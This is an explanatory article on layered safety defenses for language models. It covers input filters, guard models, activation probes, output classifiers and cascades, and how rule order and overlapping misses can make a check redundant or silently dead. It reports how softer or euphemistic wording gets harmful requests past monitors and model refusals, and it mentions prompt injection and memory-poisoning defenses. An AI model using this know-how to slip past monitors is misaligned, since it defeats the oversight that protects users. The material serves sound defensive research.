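# Safety checks made redundant by earlier filters in layered AI defenses

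## How safety checks are layered, and why one may never fire

Companies that offer language models to the public usually use several safety checks. One check may screen the request before it reaches the model, another may screen the answer before it reaches the user, and the model's own training leads it to decline some requests. Engineers call this a layered defense, and each check is a layer. It is meant to stop harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon, even when one check misses it.

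A safety layer can work correctly and still add nothing. Suppose a company runs an output classifier, a program that reads the model's answers and withholds harmful ones, and after a month it has blocked nothing. The company has paid for the computation, and users have waited slightly longer for answers. Whether this made anyone safer depends on what happened to harmful requests before they reached the classifier, and the company can learn very little about that from a count of zero.

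### The path of a request

A user might ask a chat service how to break into a neighbor's wireless network. The request first goes to an input filter, which examines only the text of the prompt. The filter may be a list of forbidden phrases or a statistical test of how improbable the text is, which detects the garbled strings that some automated attacks append to a prompt. It can block the request before the company spends anything on generating an answer, but it has no access to what the model would have said.

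The next check is a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response is harmful. It can catch a harmful request that contains none of the forbidden phrases, but it takes more computation. Some guard models check both prompts and responses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), for example, lists WildGuard as both an input guard and an output guard in its map of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The map has six stages: training, input guard, input modification (changing the prompt, for example by adding safety instructions), inference, output refinement (revising the answer) and output guard.

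If the guard model passes the request, the model itself may refuse it. Refusal needs no extra components, because it comes from training and applies to every request. It is less convenient for a company that wants to add its own restriction to another firm's model. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding such a restriction takes further training.

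A probe can also raise an alarm while the model is writing. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each next word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes defenses for higher-risk uses in which such an alarm pauses the answer on its way to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmful, the system blocks it; otherwise the answer resumes.

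The output classifier reads the model's answer and, in some systems, the user's question too. Anthropic found that attackers could get past a classifier that read only the answers, for instance by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The company's newer classifiers read both. When a classifier fires, the system doesn't always refuse the request. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a less capable model answers flagged biology requests.

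The last layer is the offline monitor, which reviews conversations afterward. It is too late to withdraw an answer, but it can connect requests that a user has spread over several days. Users can lose their accounts because of what it finds. OpenAI, for example, restricts, suspends or bans accounts whose behavior crosses its risk thresholds.

### Block set, recall and residual

A layer's block set is all the requests it would block if it received every request. In a real service, a layer receives only the requests that earlier layers pass on, so its log records its first-catch count instead, which is the number of requests it blocks in its actual position.

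A safety check can catch far fewer prompts behind an earlier filter than it would alone. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) recorded a small language model's responses to 970 test prompts, 720 labeled harmful and 250 labeled harmless. They then used the stored responses to work out what would have happened with checks around the model. The checks used Jev, a system that returns the probability that a text is harmful. The model refused 196 prompts on its own, but only 15 behind an input filter that stopped 662 prompts. The number fell because the filter had already stopped most of the prompts the model would have refused.

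Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a layer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The input filter in this test blocked 661 of the 720 harmful prompts, a recall of 92%, and one of the 250 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The unaided model had a recall of 27% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a prompt. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, recall rose to 97%, but the filter blocked 24 of the 250 harmless prompts.

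A monitor's recall means little without its false-positive rate, so Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts before comparing them. Recall also depends on which harmful requests are tested, and Karne found it was much lower on those the model would actually answer.

The residual is the set of harmful requests that every earlier layer lets through. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test the input filter missed 59 harmful prompts and the model refused 12 of those, which left a residual of 47 for the output check. However accurate the check, it could not have stopped more than that. It stopped seven, and 40 answers went out. (Not all 40 need have been dangerous. When one of the researchers read a sample of 40 answers that the unprotected model gave to harmful-labeled prompts, six turned out to be safe.)

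### Two ways to wire the layers

In a block-if-any chain, each layer either stops the request or passes it to the next layer. The simplest version has one filter before the model and one after it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) writes this as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM is the language model. An attack counts as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful.

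A chain of safety checks stops every request that at least one of its layers would block. If an input filter would block requests A, B and C, and an output classifier would block the answers to C and D, the chain stops all four. If each layer's decision on a request doesn't depend on the layer's position, swapping the two doesn't change what gets through. Mistakes also add up, so two layers that each block a different 1% of harmless requests together block 2%.

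In an escalation cascade, the early layer sends only suspicious requests onward and clears the rest without further checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer cascade built at Anthropic. A probe examines every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a separate classifier. The final verdict is a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

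The system ran for a month in shadow mode, logging its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's many false alarms are tolerable because each one only uses some computation and the user never notices it. A miss is more serious, because a harmful request that gets past the first layer of a cascade never reaches the second, as it would in a chain.

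Many services combine a chain with a cascade. In the test by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, a prompt that scored 0.9 or more went no further, as in a chain. A prompt that scored below 0.3 went to the model, and its answer skipped the output check, as in a cascade. The output check ran only on answers to prompts that scored in between.

### Four explanations of a silent check

The output classifier's log could be empty for four broad reasons: no harmful requests arrived, earlier layers blocked them all, an earlier layer cleared them so that they never reached the classifier, or the classifier is broken. The comparison below takes each reason on its own, using invented figures for a month in which either 200 harmful requests arrive or none do.

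| Explanation | Harmful requests arriving | Blocked earlier | Cleared earlier | Reaching the classifier | Blocks in its log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful requests arrived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier layers blocked them all | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier layer cleared them | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| The classifier is broken | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

An ordinary log records only what a layer blocks, so the company has only the last column. The output classifier's log has no entry for requests that an earlier layer stopped, that took a path around the classifier, or that the classifier should have examined but did not. The input filter's log lists the requests that the filter blocked, but nobody has separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones blocked by mistake. It also doesn't show what the output classifier would have done with them.

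Published results show that earlier layers can block most harmful requests before they reach a later check. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took 520 of their prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The input filter stopped 510 of these and the model refused five. Three answers went to the output check, which blocked two. Someone who tested the service on AdvBench alone would conclude that the output check received almost nothing to judge. On the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which are harder to classify, the output check received 33 answers and blocked five. A filter can also be broad by design. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology check placed behind such a filter would have had almost nothing to judge.

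In the same experiment, earlier clearing let 214 answers to low-scoring prompts skip the output check, including 11 answers to prompts labeled harmful. The check never recorded these 11, so nobody could tell from its record that the prompts had been sent.

A check can fail to fire because its program has crashed, but also because it is turned off or covers only some of the routes into a service. Anthropic disclosed a case of a check being off in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. OpenAI does not apply its monitor for misaligned behavior to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of its programming interfaces, so the absence of alerts from that interface provides no information about the model.

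The software that serves the model can introduce a subtler fault. To save time, it replays recorded sequences of computations and reuses stored results for text it has already processed. Zhang and colleagues explain that either shortcut can keep a check on the model's activations from running while the model continues to answer normally. They propose recording one of three outcomes for every request: the evaluation completed, the request never reached the evaluation, or the evaluation failed. The second outcome is common and harmless. For example, a check that runs after the 64th token (a word or piece of a word) will not run on a 40-token answer. A log that records only blocks can't distinguish a request that passed the check from one where the check failed or never ran. It also allows a check that no request reaches to stop working without anyone noticing.

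A check can run on every request and still miss every attack of a certain kind. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probe blocked none of the prompts that an attacking program had optimized against it, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless text.

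A count of zero blocks is somewhat informative when traffic is heavy, because classifiers also raise false alarms. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, six of the 13 answers that the output check blocked were replies to harmless prompts. Anthropic reports that its production system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, a check that examined a million harmless exchanges in a month would block about 500 of them. If it blocks none, a lack of harmful requests cannot fully explain why. Either harmless traffic is not reaching the check, or earlier layers are blocking the same harmless exchanges first, or the check is faulty.

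Companies accept the cost of several layers in the hope that, as Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, "if one detector misses, another may catch." How often that happens depends on how much the layers' misses overlap. Suppose that two layers each miss a tenth of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same tenth, one in ten does, and the company could remove either layer without letting any more through. Testing the layers separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each layer has a recall of 90% in both. The company can distinguish them by running both layers on the same requests and counting the misses they share. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that the security literature had recommended stacking safeguards without making that measurement for any pair of them.

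## When order changes the outcome and when it changes only the credit

A company that has run all its layers on the same requests can also work out what would happen if it rearranged them. Swapping two layers of a block-if-any chain doesn't change what gets through, and the same holds for any number of checks in any order. The only conditions are that each check gives a request the same verdict whatever came before, and that it leaves the request unaltered. The proof takes two lines:

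1. A request gets through only if every check passes it, so it must lie outside every block set.
2. The chain therefore blocks the union of the block sets, B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ, and a union does not depend on the order of its sets.

In *FIREMAN*, Yuan, Mai and colleagues use the same equation for network firewalls in series, which together deny any traffic that at least one of them would deny alone.

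Order changes the first-catch counts, because the check in position k logs only the requests in Bₖ that are in none of the earlier block sets. It also changes how many verdicts the chain has to compute, and so how much processing it needs.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests three prompt checks, A, B and C, on 1,000 harmful prompts and finds these overlaps (the figures are invented):

| Checks that would block the prompt | Prompts |
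|---|---|
| A, B and C | 480 |
| A and B only | 170 |
| A and C only | 20 |
| B and C only | 90 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 60 |
| C only | 10 |
| None | 140 |

Alone, A would block 700 prompts, B would block 800 and C would block 600. The company can chain them in six orders:

| Order | A logs | B logs | C logs | Total blocked | Verdicts computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 700 | 150 | 10 | 860 | 1,450 |
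| A, C, B | 700 | 60 | 100 | 860 | 1,500 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 800 | 10 | 860 | 1,350 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 800 | 30 | 860 | 1,370 |
| C, A, B | 200 | 60 | 600 | 860 | 1,600 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 230 | 600 | 860 | 1,570 |

The checks block the same 860 prompts and let the same 140 through in every order, but the order changes how many blocks each check logs. In the order A, B, C, check C logs ten blocks and seems almost useless. In the order C, A, B, check C logs 600 and check B logs 60, so B seems the weakest, although it has the highest recall. A check's count when it runs last is its leave-one-out contribution. Its average count over all six orders is its Shapley value, which is another way to divide the credit.

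### Four ways in which order can matter

**Rules that allow.** A firewall decides which packets, the small units of network traffic, may enter or leave a network. Under first-match, it reads its rules from the top and applies the first one that fits the packet. Yuan and colleagues give an example with two rules, which in words are:

1. Accept all outgoing TCP traffic from addresses that begin with 192.168.
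2. Deny outgoing TCP traffic from addresses that begin with 192.168.1 if it is going to port 3127.

The MyDoom.A worm used port 3127 as a backdoor. The second rule would block the worm's traffic by itself, but the first accepts every packet that the second would deny, so the traffic gets out. Swapping the rules would block it. The proof fails here because an early acceptance is final, as it is when the first stage of an escalation cascade clears a request.

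Some defenses edit the text that later layers read. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 defenses against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. One defense paraphrases untrusted text, which can change the wording that another defense relies on to check whether the agent's proposed actions fit the user's request. Markers that a defense adds around untrusted text can also corrupt a file identifier that the agent needs later.

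The researchers ran each combination on 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacked ones. Without defenses, the agent completed 80% of the ordinary tasks, and attackers reached their goal in 13.3% of the attacked runs. One combination of four defenses marked untrusted text, neutralized suspicious text, checked proposed actions and removed text that looked like commands. It cut the attackers' success to zero, but the agent completed only 5% of the ordinary tasks. Checking actions and removing command-like text also cut the attackers' success to zero without the other two defenses, and the agent completed 50% of the ordinary tasks. Adding the other two gave no measurable extra protection against these attacks and stopped the agent from completing most of the ordinary tasks it could still do.

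Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that failed under the four-defense stack and traced 30 of the failures to interactions between defenses. When they repaired the points where one defense passes text to the next, completion rose from 5% to 35%, and the attackers still never succeeded. An incompatible order was one of three kinds of fault they found, but their main comparison never ran the same defenses in two different orders, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from order alone.

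Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that reordering their seven layers produces a different system. Their stack runs two statistical text filters, two probes and a guard model, followed by two layers that change what the model generates. One of these last two adds text to the prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse. But the two-line proof shows that the company can rearrange the first five layers among themselves without changing what gets through, as long as those layers read the unaltered prompt. Moving the added text ahead of the probes could change the result, because the probes would then read different activations.

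The order of training can also affect the model's own refusals, because each round alters the model that the previous round produced. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) examines 144 ordered pairings of training methods meant to improve safety, privacy or fairness, and reports conflicts in 57 of them. On one Llama model, applying a privacy method after a safety method weakened the safety protection, while applying them in the reverse order slightly strengthened the privacy protection. The count does not measure how reliably each conflict would recur if the researchers repeated the training.

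Software can nest defenses so that each one calls the next as if it were calling the thing it protects. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) stacked four defenses this way to keep attackers from planting false memories in an AI agent's memory store, a database of facts from earlier conversation. Three screened each turn of a conversation before the agent stored anything from it. The other, a reranker, checked memories when the agent retrieved them to answer a question and dropped any that seemed untrustworthy.

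The reranker was written to access the store directly. In the stack it was connected to another defense instead, so it failed with an error on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs by making the reranker follow the chain of wrappers down to the store.

A crash is easier to notice than a silent failure. An earlier version of the same software counted a memory as approved if it still couldn't get a verdict after several retries. A reranker that failed this way would have approved every memory, and its log would have looked like the log of a working check that had found nothing to reject.

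Order can change the outcome when a layer's verdict depends on its record of earlier requests. Suppose a strike counter records a strike for each suspicious request and blocks everything from a user with three strikes. A user sends three crude requests for a weapon recipe, then a fourth worded so carefully that no check would flag it by itself. If the counter comes first, it records three strikes and blocks the fourth request. If a keyword filter comes first, it stops the three crude requests before the counter can record them, so the user has no strikes and the fourth request gets through. The company can prevent this by counting the filter's blocks as strikes.

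A block can also change the material that later layers judge. In Bhowmik's test, which used only harmless conversations, one of the screening defenses blocked a single turn in each of three conversations. The agent then extracted different memories from the turns that followed. In one of these conversations, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged when it ran alone and 1.3% in the full stack. Bhowmik doesn't treat this difference as an interaction, because the reranker judged different memories in the two setups.

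Chance variation makes the effects of order hard to measure. Two of the defenses never blocked anything, yet in one conversation the agent's accuracy was 6 points higher with one and 9 points higher with the other than with no defense. A company that tried each order only once could mistake variation of this size for an effect of order.

### Dead rules in firewalls

When the rules are explicit, a program can prove that a check will never act. *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls* (Al-Shaer and Hamed, 2004) classifies how firewall rules can interfere with one another. A rule is shadowed if an earlier rule with the opposite action matches every packet it does. A rule is redundant if another rule already takes the same action on the same packets, so removing it changes nothing.

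The rule against the worm's backdoor is shadowed because the rule above it accepts the same traffic. If the rule above had denied that traffic, the backdoor rule would have been redundant. Its log would be empty in both cases, but a shadowed deny rule lets through traffic it was meant to block, while a redundant one only wastes a little computation.

A program can find both faults because every rule specifies exactly which packets it matches, by protocol, address and port. The FIREMAN tool reads the rules in order and tracks the sets of packets accepted and denied so far. If everything a deny rule matches is already in the accepted set, the rule is shadowed. If everything it matches is already in the denied set, the rule is redundant. The fields that rules examine have a fixed length, so the number of possible combinations is finite. The tool stores the sets in a compact form and compares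 them whole, so it covers every possible packet without testing each one.

Comparing rules in pairs would miss some dead rules. For example, one rule might deny the lower half of an address range, another might deny the upper half, and a later rule might accept the whole range. Neither deny rule covers the accept rule alone, but together they deny every address it would accept. Prompt checks can overlap in the same way. In the 1,000-prompt example, A would block 500 of the 600 prompts that C blocks, B would block 570, and together they would block 590. If C didn't block the remaining ten, it would be a dominated layer, meaning that the other layers together would catch every harmful prompt it catches, even though neither A nor B would do so alone.

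Even experts write firewall rules that interfere with each other. In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (2005), Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy. With one firewall, the overall anomaly rate was about 8% for experts and 27% for beginners. With three firewalls, it was 18% and 39%. Yuan and colleagues found five redundancies in a real company's 36-rule firewall.

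Researchers differ on whether a firewall should block traffic that an earlier firewall already blocks. Al-Shaer and colleagues classify the repeated rule as an anomaly. Yuan and colleagues accept that it may be deliberate, since it protects the inner network if an attacker compromises the outer firewall.

The data format can also prove that a check can never block anything. One of Bhowmik's defenses was meant to block turns that did not come from the user. The test conversations had no field for a turn's origin, and the software treated every turn as the user's, so the defense could not have blocked anything in any position.

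### Dead checks in program code

A check in a program is dead if no path through the code reaches it. In 2014 Apple fixed a fault of this kind in the software that iPhones and Macs used for secure connections. When a device opens certain kinds of secure connection, the server signs a temporary key to prove that it owns the certificate it has presented. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) explains how Apple's code skipped the check on that signature. After each step of the process, the instruction "goto fail" sent the program to the end if the step had failed. In one place the instruction appeared twice. In simplified form:

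```
if (hashing step fails)      goto fail
goto fail                    <- the duplicate, which always runs
if (signature check fails)   goto fail    <- never reached
fail: return the error code
```

The duplicate had no condition, so the program always jumped to the end. The error code still held the success value from the previous step, so the function reported a valid signature every time. An attacker could present another site's certificate without the matching private key.

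The ImperialViolet post describes compiling a short program with the same fault, using two common compilers and the setting that supposedly turns on all warnings. Neither compiler warned about the unreachable code, although one has a separate option that does. Ordinary browsing would not have exposed the fault, because honest sites send valid signatures, which a working check would also have accepted. The post's test site signed with the wrong key, so any device that could load the page had the bug.

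The compiler GCC deleted a check that a programmer had written in the Linux kernel's driver for tun, a virtual network device. The flaw became public in 2009, and Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues explain the mechanism in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (2016). The driver used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, to fetch some data and only afterward checked whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing valid. The C language standard doesn't define what happens when a program uses a null pointer, so a compiler may assume that this never occurs. Since the driver had already used the pointer, GCC treated it as valid and removed the check as unnecessary.

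That assumption was unsafe. Programs normally cannot read memory at address zero, so a null pointer would have stopped the process at the earlier line. But an attacker who made that memory readable could get past that line, and the check would have been the only obstacle left. If the programmer had put the check first, GCC would have had no reason to delete it. Kernel developers later adopted a compiler option that preserves such checks.

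Wang and colleagues call this kind of code unstable. It is unnecessary under the official rules of C but necessary under the rules that programmers think apply. Their tool, Stack, detects code that an optimizer can remove only by assuming that undefined operations never happen. It found 161 previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. Similarly, a safety layer such as an output classifier may be redundant as long as the input filter works, but become the only protection once an attacker gets around the filter.

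### Why learned classifiers allow no such proof

A learned classifier has no written rule that specifies its block set. It computes a score from a text using millions or billions of learned numbers, and in practice a company finds out whether a prompt would be blocked by running the classifier on it. Nobody can do this for every prompt, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts that are 100 tokens long.

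Ordinary code connects the classifiers, so it is still possible to prove that some checks are redundant. If a service runs the same classifier twice on the same text, blocking first at a score of 0.5 and then at 0.9, and the score doesn't vary between runs, the second run can never block anything the first passed. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the output check ran only on answers to prompts with middling scores, and raising the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.9 would have stopped the check from ever running.

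A company has to use samples to compare the block sets of two different classifiers. Suppose it draws 1,000 harmful prompts at random from its traffic and finds none that only check C would block. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of harmful prompts could still be ones that only C blocks. That limit applies only to traffic like the sample, and attackers search for prompts unlike those a company has tested. Failing to find a harmful prompt that only C blocks therefore doesn't prove that C is dominated, though finding one would prove that it isn't.

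## Why monitors and model refusals catch the same requests

A model's refusals are also a layer, so they can make a monitor redundant just as another prompt check can. If a monitor in front of a model blocks 100 harmful requests and the model would have refused 95 of them, removing the monitor would let only five more through, even though the log shows 100 catches.

Karne measures this by splitting recall in two. Recall on refused requests is the share that a monitor flags of the harmful requests the model would refuse. Recall on answered requests is the share it flags of the harmful requests the model would answer. Ordinary recall is a weighted average of the two:

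recall = (share refused × recall on refused) + (share answered × recall on answered)

If the model refuses 98% of the requests in a test, a monitor can miss every request that the model would answer and still have a recall of 98%. When the monitor and the model are the only layers, the monitor's leave-one-out contribution is the number of requests it flags that the model would answer.

### The same requests in three wordings

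Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite each one at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the plain version states it, and the blunt version states it without softening. Two language models, one of which had also done the rewriting, checked that the three versions asked for the same thing. Two people then reviewed a sample of 100 requests, and one confirmed this for 97% of them and the other for 100%. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often put the plain and blunt versions in the opposite order.

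Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT received each version eight times, and a request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the plain ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482, 114 and 27.

A model can give a harmful answer to an indirect request even when it refuses the blunt version. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Two automated graders compared those answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

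Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Four were guard models that read only the prompt. Two were probes on Gemma's activations: a linear probe that reads a single token and an attention probe that reads the whole prompt. The last, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. The last column of the table counts how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed in a wording that Gemma answered. The other columns give results for the indirect wording.

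| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

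Llama Guard 3 mostly flagged requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. It flagged about 95 of the 647 indirect requests, and Gemma would have refused all but 14 of those. It flagged 94% of the blunt versions, but this added little protection because Gemma answered only 12 of them, and the guard caught six of those.

The wording of the test can also reverse the ranking of monitors. Of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard had the lowest recall on blunt requests, at 76%, but it caught the largest share of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A company that tested only with blunt prompts would have preferred Llama Guard 3, which missed more than twice as many of the 344 requests as gpt-oss-safeguard did. Even gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 39% of answered requests at the plain level, compared with 78% of refused ones.

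Severity could explain some of the gap within each level, because Gemma might answer the less serious requests while the guard models flag the more serious ones. When Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the four guard models, recall in every category was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. The guard models also had higher recall on refused requests when Qwen3-32B was the target, although for gpt-oss-safeguard the difference on indirect requests was too small to show after rounding.

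### How a high AUROC can hide the gap

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five of the seven monitors scored 0.85 or more on the indirect requests. One of the five, the attention probe, caught only 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

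AUROC hides the gap partly because it pools requests the model would refuse with those it would answer. It also covers every threshold, while a service uses only one, usually strict. For example, if every harmful prompt scored above 90% of harmless prompts but below the other 10%, AUROC would be 0.9, but a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch none of the harmful ones.

Loosening the threshold helps some monitors more than others. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the average guard model still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones. WildGuard caught both at nearly the same rate, with a ratio of 1.1, and missed only 39 of the 344 requests, down from 177. But few services could accept blocking a tenth of their harmless requests.

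### What a second monitor adds

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153 requests, and adding WildGuard reduced that to 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

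When two monitors share a false-positive budget of 1%, each needs a stricter threshold. Under that budget, no pair outperformed the best single monitor when a flag from either one counted. The best of these pairs missed 163 requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging the scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the misses to 133, but no other pair's average outperformed the best single monitor. Small differences between these counts mean little, because between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next.

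Karne concludes that stacking fails because the monitors miss the same kind of requests. The figures suggest that the shared budget also caused much of the failure. If the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, barely fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests than they would have if their misses were unrelated, but at most 23 more. This comparison probably understates the overlap, because it includes only requests that Gemma answers in softer wording, and that wording had already lowered every monitor's recall.

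### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Softer wording makes the model less likely to refuse and lowers the monitors' scores. Karne looked for the reason in Gemma's activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts defines a direction. A request's harm reading is its position along that direction, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts.

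Among requests that Gemma refused, the average reading rose from 3.1 for indirect wording to 4.9 for blunt wording. Among those it answered, the average stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. Latent Guard flags a request when the same reading exceeds 2.1, a threshold between the two groups' averages, so it flags most of what Gemma refuses and passes most of what Gemma answers.

A monitor that doesn't use the protected model's activations can still respond to the same cue. Qwen3Guard is a separate model, but a similar internal measure of harmfulness also rose in it as the wording became blunter.

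To test whether explicitness affects the guard's verdict, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text of the requests unchanged. The procedure, known as steering, had three steps:

1. For half the requests, calculate the average change in activations from the indirect version to the blunt one.
2. Take the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma answered, and add some or all of that change to the guard's activations.
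3. Count how many of these requests the guard now flags.

Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of them. Adding half the average change raised the rate to 91%, and adding the full change raised it to 100%. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%.

The change might have worked because blunt versions of harmful requests contain more signs of harm. But when Karne removed the part that lay along the guard's harm direction, the change still raised the flag rate to 85%. A change calculated entirely from harmless prompts, rewritten in the same three wordings, raised it to 96%. These results are strong evidence that bluntness itself affects Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but weaker evidence about monitors in general, because Karne steered only one guard. The activations may also represent harm in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

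### Retraining the guard

If a guard relies on explicit wording, training it on examples in which explicit wording doesn't predict harm should reduce the problem. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. Karne also included harmless examples in each retrained guard's training and reset its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

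The last column of the table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts the guard flagged. These prompts contain words associated with harm, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
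| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings produced the highest recall, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. In its training data, indirect wording had appeared almost entirely in harmful requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false alarms and kept recall at 89%. Average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts also rose, from 44% to 55%.

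The guard still flagged 9.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Karne tried to fix this by adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but average recall on the 24 other sets fell back to 44%. Many of the added prompts were indirect, and the guard apparently learned to treat indirectness as a sign of safety.

A better remedy used harmless requests containing harm-related words, again in all three wordings, and penalized changes to the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. This cut the XSTest false alarms to 4.8% and left recall on answered requests at 88%. The same approach raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests from 5% to 90%, but the guard still flagged 13% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

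### Other causes of overlap

A guard and a model can also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same material. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes several such links. The Qwen team built the guard on Qwen3 models, had other Qwen models vote on the training labels, and used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct those labels. Some of the harmful examples came from prompts that told a model to include particular keywords, which might encourage a guard to rely on explicit wording. The team tried to prevent this by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure.

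The team also used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback when training another model to be safer. This could create overlap directly, because the model learns to refuse what the guard would flag. The better this training works, the less the guard adds when the company later places it around the same model.

Karne's second target model, Qwen3-32B, was also Qwen3Guard's teacher, so it provides a rough test of whether a shared origin matters. On indirect requests, Qwen3Guard caught those that Qwen3-32B refused 1.4 times as often as those it answered. With Gemma as the target, the ratio was 2.1. The other guard models' ratios were also lower with Qwen3-32B than with Gemma. The shared origin didn't produce an unusually large gap here, but one guard-teacher pair can't rule out such an effect elsewhere.

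The results for pairs of monitors contain a stronger hint that shared data matters. The two probes and Latent Guard used examples from WildGuardMix, the dataset released with WildGuard. At a 1% false-positive budget, each of the six pairs among these four monitors missed 14 to 19 more requests than expected if their misses were independent. The other 15 pairs averaged about six more than expected. Three of the four monitors also read the same model's activations, which is another possible explanation for the excess.

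Language models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

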